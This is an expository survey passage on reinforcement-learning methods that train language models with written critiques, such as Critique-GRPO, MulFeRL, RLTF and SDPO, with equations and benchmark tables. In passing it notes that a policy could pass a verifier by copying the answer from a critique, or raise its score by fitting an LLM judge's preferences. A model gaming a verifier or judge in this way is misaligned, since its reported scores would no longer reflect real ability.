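Text2Grad's policy never reads a critique, so after a failure it still has to find a correct answer by sampling. Other methods show the policy the critique, let it write a revision, and run reinforcement learning on the revision together with the first answers. A verifier (a program or rule that checks whether an answer is correct) usually scores all of these answers, so a critique affects training only through the answers it leads to.

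### When every answer in a group is wrong

GRPO learns nothing from a problem when all eight answers in a group are wrong, because every advantage is then 0. Now suppose the policy reads a critique of one failure and writes a correct revision, which earns a reward of 1. The group has nine answers with a mean reward of 1/9. Without division by the standard deviation, the advantages are

$$\hat A_{\text{revision}} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{9} \approx +0.89, \qquad \hat A_{\text{failure}} = 0 - \tfrac{1}{9} \approx -0.11.$$

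The update makes the revision more likely and each of the eight failures slightly less likely.

Drawing more samples is an alternative to using critiques. With 24 tries, a policy that solves a problem one time in twenty has a 71 per cent chance of at least one success, but one that solves it one time in a thousand has only about a 2 per cent chance. Critiques are most useful for problems that the policy almost never solves alone but can solve with help.

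Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, measured how common such problems are. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba, with GRPO on 4,000 mathematics problems, then gave it four tries at each of the same problems. It failed all four tries on 29 per cent of them. They then asked the model to revise its failed answers after one of three critiques.

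| Critique | Failed answers corrected (%) | Problems solved at least once (%) |
|---|---|---|
| "Incorrect" | 2.1 | 7.1 |
| "Incorrect", plus the right final answer | 2.0 | 6.9 |
| Step-by-step critique by GPT-4o | 21.9 | 55.4 |

Telling the model only that its answer is "incorrect" comes close to a retry baseline, the improvement a model makes when it simply tries again. With step-by-step critiques, the model solved almost eight times as many previously failed problems, although GPT-4o produced a usable critique for only 60 per cent of the failed answers. The gap was smaller for Qwen3-8B, a stronger model that reasons at length before answering. It failed persistently on only 3.75 per cent of the problems, and it solved 20 per cent of those with detailed critiques, against 9 per cent with "incorrect".

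GPT-4o was given the reference answer when it wrote its critiques, and the example critique that Zhang and colleagues print ends by stating that answer. Since the verifier checks only the final answer, a policy could pass by copying it from the critique. Providing the right answer alone hardly helped, which suggests that the explanation mattered. But the policy might just be more likely to copy an answer that comes with an explanation, and the experiment cannot distinguish this from correcting the solution.

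### How Critique-GRPO works

Critique-GRPO, which Zhang and colleagues built on this result, starts like GRPO. The policy writes seven answers to a problem, and a rule-based verifier gives each a reward of 1 or 0. GPT-4o writes a step-by-step critique that ends in a verdict. If the verdict contradicts the verifier, GPT-4o writes the critique again.

When none of the seven answers is correct, the policy revises each one, with the question, the answer and its critique in the prompt. One correct revision, or a random one if none is correct, then joins the training group. The main text limits revision to these failed groups to save computation, but the pseudocode in the appendix revises every answer. Zhang and colleagues tried ratios of first answers to revisions from 1:1 to 7:1. With more revisions, the policy's output suddenly became more random late in training and its performance fell.

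All eight answers share one baseline, the group's mean reward. The objective is a sum,

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathcal{J}_{\text{first}}(\theta) + \mathcal{J}_{\text{revision}}(\theta),$$

in which the first term is the usual clipped GRPO objective, without the KL penalty. The second term treats the revision as if it were an answer to the question alone. The policy wrote it with a critique in view, but the update raises its probability without one, so as to improve the first answer.

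This creates a difficulty. Some of the most valuable tokens in a revision are ones the policy would hardly ever have written unprompted. Critique-GRPO therefore replaces PPO's probability ratio, for revisions only, with a shaping function taken from earlier work on learning from other models' solutions. If $p_t$ is the current probability of token $t$ given the question and the preceding tokens, the function and its gradient are

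$$\rho_t = \frac{p_t}{p_t + \kappa}, \qquad \nabla_\theta \rho_t = \frac{\kappa\, p_t}{(p_t+\kappa)^2}\,\nabla_\theta \log p_t, \qquad \kappa = 0.1.$$

The fraction in front of $\nabla_\theta \log p_t$ scales the token's contribution to the update. It is 0.09 for a token with probability 0.9, 0.14 at 0.5, and peaks at 0.25 when the probability is 0.1. It then falls to 0.08 at 0.01 and 0.01 at 0.001. The update therefore gives the most weight to tokens that are unlikely but possible under the policy, and very little to those with probability near zero.

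Zhang and colleagues write that the function also penalizes unfamiliar mistakes. It can't do this if the model revises only when every answer in the group is wrong, because an incorrect revision then leaves every reward, and so every advantage, at 0.

Training on revisions as if they were first answers can also teach odd habits. The paper's example of a successful revision opens with a promise to revise the solution by "addressing the issues identified in the critique". A policy that learned to write this from the question alone would refer to a critique that didn't exist.

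Zhang and colleagues support the method with a theoretical argument about search. Suppose a solution has $L$ steps with $S$ options each. A policy that learns only whether the whole solution is right may have to try on the order of $S^L$ solutions. It needs about $L \times S$ tries if a critic points out the first wrong step, and about $L$ if the critic also corrects that step. With ten steps and five options, these numbers are 9.8 million, 50 and 10. The argument explains well why locating an error helps so much more than a verdict, but it assumes a critic that is never wrong and a policy that guesses blindly and follows every correction. The real policy left 45 per cent of the failed problems unsolved after detailed critiques.

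### What Critique-GRPO achieved

Zhang and colleagues trained two models on the same 4,000 problems and tested their first answers on five mathematics benchmarks and three covering science and general knowledge. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers across all eight benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0 | 53.2 |
| Imitating correct revisions only | 35.2 | 59.5 |
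| GRPO | 41.2 | 63.8 |
| Dr. GRPO | 42.7 | 64.5 |
| Critique-GRPO, "incorrect" | 44.6 | 66.0 |
| Critique-GRPO, "incorrect" plus the answer | 45.3 | 66.3 |
| Critique-GRPO, step-by-step critiques | 47.1 | 68.3 |

The abstract measures its gains of 15 to 21.6 points for Qwen models against untrained models. Dr. GRPO is the fairest comparison because Critique-GRPO adopts its corrections to GRPO, and Critique-GRPO beats it by 4.4 points on the first model and 3.8 on the second. Training a model to imitate correct revisions, much as ILF does, helped far less than any form of reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on revisions of the remaining failures after GRPO had finished reached 43.2 on Qwen2.5-7B-Base, so using revisions throughout training seems to be better than adding them afterwards.

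The average weights every benchmark equally, regardless of size. With Qwen2.5-7B-Base, Critique-GRPO solved nine more of the 40 AMC 2023 problems than Dr. GRPO, which accounts for almost two thirds of its lead. The lead averages 1.8 points over the other seven benchmarks, and Dr. GRPO was slightly ahead on MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. With Qwen3-8B, two thirds of the lead comes from seven problems in AMC 2023 and AIME 2024.

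An ablation on Qwen2.5-7B-Base shows which parts of the method mattered. Starting from 42.7, adding one random revision to each group raised the average to 43.3, preferring correct revisions raised it to 44.0, and the shaping function raised it to 47.1. Putting revisions in the group is therefore not enough by itself. The policy also has to learn from their unfamiliar tokens, which ordinary GRPO updates do poorly. (AMC 2023 again supplies most of the last step.)

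The method used slightly more computation than GRPO, with 245 GPU-hours against 240 on Qwen2.5-7B-Base and 315 against 296 on Qwen3-8B. These figures do not measure the cost of the GPT-4o critiques.

### Who wrote the critiques

On Qwen2.5-7B-Base, Critique-GRPO scored 4.4 points higher than Dr. GRPO. When the critique was only the word "incorrect", the gain was still 2.0 points, so almost half of the benefit came from giving the policy another try and training on the result. More detail helped only up to a point. Critiques of about 680 tokens gave an average score of 47.1, and those three times as long gave 46.0.

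The choice of critic mattered little in this study. The average was 46.8 with Llama 3.1 405B as the critic, 47.1 with GPT-4o, and 48.0 with DeepCritic-7B, a small model trained to critique mathematics. These differences are too small to rank the three critics, but the result suggests that a critic need not be much larger than the policy.

A policy can also be its own critic. Qwen3-8B reached 68.1 when it critiqued its own answers with the reference answer in view, about the same as with GPT-4o's critiques. Without the reference answer, when it also had to decide which answers were right, it reached 66.1, still above GRPO's 63.8. These results are good evidence that Critique-GRPO does more than pass GPT-4o's knowledge to a smaller model. They also suggest that access to the reference answer helps more than a stronger critic does. In another experiment, the weaker Qwen3-8B-Base wrote the revisions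 for Qwen3-8B, which then scored 65.6.

These comparisons concern the critic used during training. The trained policies answered every test question without a critique, so the results do not measure whether a policy trained with one critic could use another's advice. Critique-GRPO never rewards a policy for using a critique well, and Zhang and colleagues report that their policies sometimes failed to follow critiques, which they attribute to the lack of training in revision.

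### MulFeRL

*MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses feedback only for the problems that GRPO cannot learn from. It classifies each group of eight answers by their rewards as failed if every answer is wrong, solved if every answer is right, and contrastive if the group contains both.

If the first group is contrastive, the policy trains on it with ordinary GRPO. If the group is solved, the algorithm moves on. If the group failed, GPT-4o reads the eight answers in pairs, criticises each pair, and merges the four critiques into one that names the earliest mistake and lists steps for fixing it. Li and colleagues forbid GPT-4o to reveal the final answer or write out a full solution. The policy writes eight new answers using this feedback, and if they all fail too, it gets one more round. The policy trains only on the first contrastive group.

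The policy writes each new answer from the problem and the feedback without seeing the earlier attempts, so the new answers are not strictly revisions. Li and colleagues insert the feedback in a fixed slot at the start of the policy's reasoning, and the policy continues from there. The loss excludes the feedback tokens. When they put the same feedback into an ordinary prompt instead, the average score for Qwen2.5-7B-Base fell from 46.3 to 43.9.

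Feedback can also work too well for GRPO. If all eight new answers are correct, their rewards are equal and the advantages are zero once more. MulFeRL handles this case by comparing across rounds. It pairs each correct answer $y^+$ at random with a wrong answer $y^-$ from the previous round and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = -\log \sigma\big(\tau\,[\,s(y^+, c^+) - s(y^-, c^-) - m\,]\big), \qquad s(y, c) = \frac{1}{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid c)}.$$

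Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $m$ is an optional margin, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference policy. The score $s$ measures how much more likely an answer is, per token, under the policy being trained than under the reference policy. The loss resembles DPO's, except that a verifier decides which answer is better and the two answers have different prompts. The prompt $c^+$ includes the latest feedback and $c^-$ does not.

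If each new answer is independently correct with probability $q$, all eight are correct with probability $q^8$, which is 0.4 per cent for $q = 0.5$ and 43 per cent for $q = 0.9$. This loss therefore applies mainly when the feedback has made a problem easy. Removing it still lowered the average for Qwen2.5-7B-Base by 3.7 points, to 42.5.

That effect is hard to explain with the listed settings. Li and colleagues give $\tau = 0.005$ and multiply the loss by 0.01. At the start of training, when the two scores are about equal and the margin is zero, the derivative of the weighted loss with respect to the score gap has a size of 0.01 × 0.005 × 0.5, or 0.000025. A GRPO update with an advantage of 1 would be about 40,000 times as strong. It seems likelier that 0.005 is the temperature and $\tau$ is its inverse, 200, which would make the size of the derivative exactly 1.

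Unlike Critique-GRPO, MulFeRL keeps the feedback in the prompt in both kinds of update when it computes the probability of a correct new answer. The policy learns to solve the problem with feedback, and its improvement without feedback has to come from generalization. When the prompt has no feedback, the pair loss only makes wrong first answers less likely. The slot may help the policy generalize, since at test time the policy may fill it with its own advice before it starts on the solution.

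### What a competitor's rerun can show

Li and colleagues trained models with several earlier methods in their own setup. They used 4,000 problems from the same collection as Zhang and colleagues, and the same eight benchmarks. SDPO trains the policy to match, without seeing feedback, the predictions it makes when it sees feedback. RLTF-FM, one version of Song and colleagues' method, also trains the policy to predict the critique. The table shows averages over five runs, without feedback at test time.

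| Method | Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2 | 50.3 |
| SDPO | 38.8 | 61.5 |
| RLTF-FM | 39.1 | 62.8 |
| GRPO | 39.6 | 61.2 |
| Dr. GRPO | 40.0 | 61.3 |
| Critique-GRPO | 42.8 | 63.7 |
| Imitating GPT-4o, at equal API cost | 44.1 | 66.2 |
| MulFeRL | 46.3 | 68.4 |

On Qwen2.5-7B-Base, SDPO and RLTF-FM score slightly below plain GRPO, but this doesn't show that critiques did harm. The averages vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.6 to 0.7, so with five runs each, gaps of 0.5 and 0.8 points could easily be chance. On Qwen3-4B-Instruct, both methods beat GRPO. Li and colleagues reran only the critique-predicting version of Song and colleagues' method, so the table has no results for the self-distillation version.

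A more general problem with reruns by competitors is that researchers know their own method best and have more reason to tune it, while a rival method often gets default settings on a task its inventors did not choose. A low score may mean that the method is weak, that it needed different settings, or that it does not suit the model. Critique-GRPO averaged 47.1 in its original paper and 42.8 in the rerun. Part of the drop comes from the test procedure, since Zhang and colleagues always took the most likely next token in the original and Li and colleagues sampled at random in the rerun. But Critique-GRPO's score fell by 4.3 points between the two papers, more than the untrained model's (1.9) or Dr. GRPO's (2.6).

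The rerun by Li and colleagues is much better evidence where it favors Critique-GRPO, because they had nothing to gain from the method doing well. Critique-GRPO still beat Dr. GRPO by 2.8 points on one model and 2.4 on the other. Its lead on AMC 2023 shrank from 22.5 points to 4.5, which supports the suspicion that luck on a few problems had inflated the original result. The remaining advantage is smaller but spread over nearly all the benchmarks. The best current estimate of Critique-GRPO's effect in this setting is probably two to three points.

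These studies include no such outside check of MulFeRL's 3.4-point lead over Critique-GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B-Base. MulFeRL had more computation in the comparison, because it can draw 24 answers on a failed problem where GRPO draws eight, and extra samples alone would include a correct answer to some of those problems. MulFeRL's output format does not explain the lead, since GRPO and Critique-GRPO both lost 2 to 3 points when Li and colleagues made them use it. Training the model to imitate GPT-4o's answers, for about the same spending on GPT-4o, also beat every method except MulFeRL. Simpler methods may therefore achieve much of the gain from an expensive critic when the critic can solve the problems itself.

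Li and colleagues also found that the choice of critic mattered much more than Zhang and colleagues had found. On Qwen3-4B-Instruct, MulFeRL averaged 68.4 with GPT-4o as the critic, 66.8 with GPT-4o-mini, 65.6 with a frozen copy of the policy's starting model and 61.3 with Qwen3-1.7B, which is no better than GRPO without any critic. Critique-GRPO with the same 1.7B critic scored 58.2, three points below GRPO, so a sufficiently weak critic evidently does the policy more harm than good. The critics that Zhang and colleagues compared all had at least 7 billion parameters, and their critique prompt included the reference answer, whereas MulFeRL's critic has to find the mistake on its own.

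### Rewarding the first answer and the use of feedback

Critique-GRPO trains the first answer and leaves the skill of revising to chance. Two other methods from 2026 add a second loss for that skill. Both have the form

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{revise}}.$$

The answer loss groups first answers and revisions together and trains the policy to produce the good ones from the original prompt alone. The revision loss compares revisions with one another and trains the policy with the feedback still in its prompt. The multi-turn objective of Song and colleagues also rewards both turns, but it never trains the policy to give the revision as its first answer.

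Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026; not the Critique-GRPO group) tested such a pair of losses in *FBOS-RL*, mainly on TravelPlanner, a benchmark of trip planning under budgets and other constraints. A program checks each itinerary and writes the feedback, for example by naming a constraint the plan violates. The policy writes $n$ first answers, receives feedback on each, and writes $k$ revisions for each piece of feedback.

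Suppose $n = 2$ and $k = 4$, and both first answers fail. Two of the four revisions of the first plan succeed, and all four revisions of the second fail. The answer loss is computed over all ten plans together. Their mean reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the two successes get an advantage of +2 and the eight failures get −0.5. The revision loss is computed separately for each set of four revisions. In the first set, the successes get +1 and the failures −1, while in the second, all the advantages are zero. Because the four revisions in a set share the same first plan and the same feedback, differences between their rewards can only come from what the policy did with the feedback. If all four revisions in a set had succeeded, their advantages in the revision loss would have been zero, but the answer loss would still have trained the policy to write such plans on the first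 attempt.

Zhang and colleagues expect the two losses to help each other. Better revisions give the answer loss better examples, and better first answers get feedback on subtler mistakes than a wrong format. Their measurements on Qwen3-14B support the first effect. Adding the revision loss to the answer loss raised both the average and the best scores of the revisions written during training. This is direct evidence that the policy became better at using feedback, though only feedback from the program it trained with, on the problems it trained on.

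With the same number of sampled answers, the new method raised the share of fully valid plans from GRPO's 65.2 per cent to 68.7 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 84.2 to 87.4 per cent for Qwen3-14B. These are relative gains of 5.4 and 3.8 per cent, less than the 7.91 and 5.93 per cent reported in the paper's text. They also compare peak scores on the validation set used during training, which inflates the results of both methods. The gain in speed is more impressive, as the new method reached GRPO's best result with 1.5 times fewer sampled answers on Llama and 2.1 times fewer on Qwen3-14B.

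*Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to tasks where no program can check the answer. Its model, DITTO, plays a person, such as a character from a novel, a chatbot user or a pupil who makes a typical mistake in mathematics. A language model judge gives a score and a written reflection on what went wrong. DITTO then writes one new answer for each reflection, and the answer loss treats all first and second answers as one group.

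DITTO's revision loss treats the second answers as their own group. Each has a different reflection in its prompt, unlike in FBOS-RL. A second answer may therefore score above the group's mean because its reflection was unusually helpful, whether or not the policy used it well. This makes the training signal noisier.

The two methods also differ in how they account for the feedback the policy saw when writing its revisions. For a token with a probability of 0.6 with the feedback in view and 0.06 without it, FBOS-RL divides the second probability by the first, which gives a ratio of 0.1, and applies Critique-GRPO's shaping function to the result. DITTO uses the probability without feedback in both the numerator and the denominator, so its ratio starts at 1, as if the policy had written the token unaided. This is simpler, but it doesn't correct for the feedback's influence on the revisions,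 so the update favours whatever the feedback elicited.

The untrained Qwen3-8B averaged 0.533 across ten tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.678 for GRPO and 0.726 for DITTO. Sun and colleagues found that DITTO's largest gain over GRPO was on TwinVoice, a test of imitating a particular person (0.61 against 0.47). GRPO was slightly ahead on two tasks, dialogue in the role of a literary character (0.541 against 0.512) and reproducing pupils' mistakes (0.58 against 0.56). On open-ended tasks such as the dialogues, the judge supplies both the feedback and the reward, so a policy can raise its score by fitting the judge's preferences as well as by behaving more like a person.

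## Training the first answer to need no critique

Song and colleagues found that a policy trained with multi-turn GRPO can become good at revising while its first answers stay poor. On Shortest Path, a puzzle about finding a route through a grid, 84 per cent of its revisions were correct, compared with 38 per cent of its first answers. Those first answers were no better than the ones produced after GRPO without critiques.

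The likely reason is that the update for a revision $y_1$ follows $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x_1)$, where the prompt $x_1$ contains the first answer and the critique. As in MulFeRL, any improvement in answering from the original prompt $x_0$ alone must come from generalization. The reward may add to the problem, because most of these training conversations end once an answer is correct. If the total reward sums only the rewards received, it is 1 for a correct first answer and $\gamma$, the discount on second-turn rewards, for a wrong answer followed by a correct revision. With $\gamma$ near 1, the policy gets almost no more reward for being right the first time than for being right on the revision.

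### Turning revisions into first answers

Song and colleagues presented two remedies at ICML 2026. The first, RLTF-SD (for "self-distillation"), samples an answer, obtains a critique, samples a revision, and then trains the policy to write that revision from the original prompt. Critique-GRPO and DITTO include a similar step. The derivation of RLTF-SD shows what such a step leaves out.

The aim is to maximise the expected reward of first answers using samples that the policy wrote with a critique in view. Multiplying and dividing by $\pi(y \mid x_1)$ gives

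$$J_{\text{single}} = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x_0)\,R(x_0,y) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x_1)\,\frac{\pi(y \mid x_0)}{\pi(y \mid x_1)}\,R(x_0,y) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1 \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x_1)}\left[w(y_1)\,R(x_0,y_1)\right],$$

where $w(y_1) = \pi(y_1 \mid x_0)/\pi(y_1 \mid x_1)$ is the importance weight. The identity holds as long as the critique never rules out an answer that the policy could have written without it. Differentiating the numerator of $w$ gives the gradient

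$$\nabla J_{\text{single}} = \mathbb{E}_{y_1 \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x_1)}\left[w(y_1)\,R(x_0,y_1)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x_0)\right].$$

Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, and the policy gives the right one 5 per cent of the time without a critique and 90 per cent of the time with one. A right revision has a weight of 0.05/0.9, or about 0.06, and a wrong one has a weight of 0.95/0.1, or 9.5. The weights keep the estimate unbiased by cancelling the help that the critique gave.

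For long answers this breaks down, because the weight is a product of one ratio per token. On problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the two probabilities of an answer differed on average by a factor of about $e^{142}$, or $10^{62}$. A revision is normally likelier under the prompt that produced it, so nearly all revisions would get a weight close to zero, and the estimate would depend on a few rare ones with enormous weights. Clipping the weights limits the damage, but training was still unstable with two kinds of clipping. Song and colleagues therefore drop the weights:

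$$g_{\text{SD}} = \mathbb{E}_{y_1 \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x_1)}\left[A(y_1)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x_0)\right].$$

This update is no longer the gradient of the first answer's expected reward. Like DITTO's update, it favours whatever the critique elicited. To limit this bias, the revision prompt instructs the policy to write a fresh solution and not to mention the critique or its earlier attempt.

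### Which baseline to subtract

GRPO would usually take the mean reward of the revisions as its baseline, which gives no update when all of them are correct. If revisions of a problem succeed 95 per cent of the time, all the revisions in a group of eight will be correct about 66 per cent of the time ($0.95^8$), even if the first answer is still usually wrong.

RLTF-SD subtracts the mean reward of the first answers instead. If that mean is 0.2, each successful revision gets an advantage of +0.8 and each failed one gets −0.2. The baseline rises as first answers improve, so the updates from successful revisions fade only when the policy can answer correctly without the critique. Subtracting the reward of each revision's own first answer is another option, but it would give a correct revision of a correct answer an advantage of zero and would usually make the estimate noisier.

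The first-turn baseline changes the expected update only when importance weights are omitted. In the example, the average advantage is then 0.95 × 0.8 − 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.75, which pulls first answers toward the revisions as a whole. A baseline taken from the revisions would make the average zero. Part of the method's success may come from this extra imitation. But imitation alone, training only on correct revisions much as Imitation learning from Language Feedback does, worked less well than RLTF-SD with either baseline.

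The policy keeps practising revision as well, because Song and colleagues add this update to the ordinary multi-turn one.

### Predicting the critique

The second method, RLTF-FM (for "feedback modeling"), trains the policy to write the critique itself. A template $f$ presents the question and an answer and asks for criticism, and the policy learns to predict what the critic wrote:

$$\max_\pi\ J_{\text{multi}}(\pi) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h} -\log \pi\big(c_h \mid f(x_h, y_h)\big)\right].$$

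First answers can improve even though this extra term contains no better answer for the policy to learn from, partly because a critique carries more information than a reward. If every answer in a group is wrong, each has an advantage of zero, but its critique may run to 200 words, and every token of that critique affects the weights. Song and colleagues prove that if a policy succeeds with probability $\varepsilon$, finding even the sign of one component of the reward gradient takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ answers. Under simplifying assumptions, they also show that predicting critiques changes the model's internal representations in directions where rewards provide little signal. They do not prove that these changes raise the reward.

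### How much first answers improved

The policy was Llama 3.1 8B, and the critic was the much larger Qwen3-235B. The table gives the percentage of correct first answers. In Knights and Knaves, the policy uses a set of statements to work out who lies and who tells the truth. In Binary Matrix, it finds each cell's distance to the nearest zero. DAPO and DeepMath are sets of training problems.

| Test | Untrained | GRPO, one turn | GRPO, two turns | RLTF-SD | RLTF-FM |
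|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500 (DAPO) | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| MATH500 (DeepMath) | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
| AIME 2024 (DAPO) | 2.5 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 8.3 |
| AIME 2024 (DeepMath) | 2.5 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

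Both methods more than double GRPO's score on two of the puzzles. The gains in mathematics are far smaller, at 2 to 8 points over one-turn GRPO on MATH500 and less than one extra problem out of 30 on AIME. MulFeRL's rerun of RLTF-FM on other models also found little or no gain over GRPO in mathematics. Practice in revising usually does little for first answers, but on Binary Matrix two-turn GRPO reached 95 per cent without any distillation.

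The puzzles suit these methods because one generator produces the training and test puzzles, and because GRPO alone can get stuck. On Shortest Path, the policy trained with GRPO alone learned to answer "infeasible" for every grid. In one example from training with critiques, the policy made the same mistake. The critic pointed out a legal move it had missed, then listed every cell of a route to the destination, which amounts to a full solution. Some of the gain may therefore come from copying a stronger model's solutions. A comparison with direct imitation of Qwen3-235B would have shown how much.

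In story writing, a language model rated the results from 1 to 10. RLTF-SD reached 8.80 and RLTF-FM 8.40, compared with 6.83 for single-turn GRPO. Feedback Descent, which uses critiques to rewrite the prompt without changing the model's weights, reached 8.25.

Song and colleagues also replaced every critique with a sentence stating only whether the previous answer was correct. RLTF-SD then did clearly worse on Knights and Knaves and on MATH500, so its gains do not come only from training on second attempts. The change made little difference to two-turn GRPO's first answers on Knights and Knaves, as expected if the critique's content seldom affects first answers without distillation.

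### Scoring the original answer again

RLTF-SD needs a complete revision before it can learn anything. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, do without one. In their method, SDPO, the policy writes an answer, and the same model then reads that answer again with feedback $f$ in its prompt. They call the model in this second role the self-teacher. It generates no text. At each position it supplies a probability for every possible next token, and training moves the policy's own probabilities toward these:

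$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SDPO}} = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\ \Big\|\ \mathrm{stopgrad}\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\Big).$$

The KL divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, and "stopgrad" means that the update leaves the self-teacher's side fixed. The result is a policy gradient in which each candidate token $v$ at each position has its own advantage:

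$$\hat A_t(v) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

In one example, a user wants a function that returns the numbers from 1 to $n$. The policy writes `range(1, n + 1)`, and the feedback is "Don't include n." Suppose that after `n` the policy gave the plus sign a probability of 0.8 and the closing bracket 0.1, and that the feedback swaps these probabilities. The plus sign then has an advantage of −2.08 and the bracket +2.08. Tokens the feedback doesn't affect have advantages near zero. Text2Grad also gives each token its own reward, but only for tokens the policy wrote, while SDPO can make a better token more likely even if the policy never sampled it.

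For programming, the feedback combined error messages from failed tests with a correct solution, if the policy had found one in the same group of answers. On 131 problems from LiveCodeBench v6, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 27.9 per cent to 48.8 with SDPO and to 41.2 with GRPO, and SDPO needed a quarter as many answers to match GRPO's final score. The policy appears to have trained on the same problems with half of the tests, so these scores do not measure how well it would do on new problems. In science and tool use, the only feedback was a correct answer from the same group. SDPO's accuracy averaged about 70 per cent, against 67 for GRPO, although GRPO scored higher in biology.

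Several ablations show where SDPO's gain in programming came from. SDPO still beat GRPO when Hübotter and colleagues averaged its advantages into one number per answer, so the feedback helped even without token-level credit. After 60 training steps, SDPO reached 39.9 per cent with error messages alone, 42.6 with the policy's own solutions alone and 48.3 with both. Adding the original attempt to the self-teacher's prompt lowered the 48.3 to 44.5, because the self-teacher then tended to stay close to the attempt. Imitating the self-teacher's correct answers gave 42.7. SDPO therefore did better than simple imitation here, but the comparison does not show whether it beats RLTF-SD, which also learns from failed revisions.

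The method depends on a model that can use feedback. SDPO's lead over GRPO grew with model size, and SDPO did worse than GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B. The self-teacher also has to change slowly, if at all. When the self-teacher was always the current policy, training eventually diverged, and the best score was 36.1 per cent. A frozen copy of the starting model reached 48.8 per cent, and a slowly updated copy reached 49.3 per cent.

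A self-teacher can be useful even when it cannot solve the problem. Hübotter and colleagues trained the model separately on each of nine programming problems that it almost never solved, using only the feedback on its failures. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53 per cent of runs, compared with 42 per cent for independent sampling and 36 per cent for a long conversation containing the same kind of feedback.

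### Why a better teacher can make a policy worse

SDPO assumes that a policy improves when it moves toward a version of itself that does better. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) proves that this assumption can fail in two ways.

Their first counterexample has three possible answers. The self-teacher's expected reward is 0.325 and the policy's is 0.275. The last two columns show how much each answer's probability changes, per unit of step size, after an idealized small step (a natural-gradient step) on each of two losses.

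| Answer | Reward | Policy | Self-teacher | Change with SDPO's KL | Change with cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 0.05 | 0.30 | +0.13 | +0.25 |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.64 | −0.40 |
| Bad | 0 | 0.50 | 0.65 | +0.52 | +0.15 |

SDPO's loss weights each change by the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability and the self-teacher's. The policy gives the mediocre answer nine times the self-teacher's probability, so the update reduces that answer's probability most, and most of the freed probability goes to the bad answer. The expected reward changes at a rate of 0.13 − 0.32 = −0.19. If the self-teacher stayed fixed and training continued, this policy would eventually match the self-teacher and earn its higher reward, so the example proves only a temporary loss. Recovery is not guaranteed in real training, because the self-teacher also changes and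 the policy may be unable to match it.

The second counterexample concerns where training ends. An answer has two tokens, each $a$, $b$ or $c$, and earns a reward of 1 if the first is $b$. The policy can adjust the probability $p$ of starting with $a$, but the remaining probability is always split equally between $b$ and $c$. Both the policy and the self-teacher begin by choosing the first token uniformly. After $a$, however, the self-teacher chooses the second token with probabilities the policy cannot match, which leaves a divergence of at least $\log 2$.

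SDPO compares the distributions one token at a time and ignores how an early token leads to later disagreement. The first-token distributions already match, so $p$ stays at 1/3 and the expected reward is 1/3. The full gradient also charges the first token for the disagreement that follows it. With the best possible second token, the loss is

$$F(p) = p\log(3p) + (1-p)\log\frac{3(1-p)}{2} + p\log 2, \qquad F'(p) = \log\frac{4p}{1-p}.$$

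The derivative is zero at $p = 1/5$, where the policy starts with $b$ two fifths of the time and the expected reward is 2/5. The proof shows that a token-by-token update can settle on a worse policy, but not that the full gradient is generally better. If the reward were for starting with $a$ instead, the same calculation would give 1/3 for SDPO's update and 1/5 for the full gradient.

The remedy, DistIL, changes both parts. It replaces SDPO's KL divergence with the cross-entropy $H_t = -\sum_v \pi_T(v \mid s_t)\log\pi_\theta(v \mid s_t)$, where $\pi_T$ is the self-teacher and $s_t$ is the prompt plus the answer so far. It also keeps the term for later disagreement:

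$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{DistIL}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \Big(\nabla_\theta H_t + \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\sum_{\tau>t}H_\tau\Big)\right].$$

In the three-answer example, a small step to reduce the cross-entropy moves every probability straight toward the self-teacher's. The reward rises at a rate of 0.25 − 0.20 = 0.05, the difference between the self-teacher's expected reward and the policy's. Agrawal and colleagues prove this in general for a fixed distribution of partial answers and a policy flexible enough to move in the self-teacher's direction. Cross-entropy can also be estimated from samples, so a person or a closed model could take the self-teacher's place.

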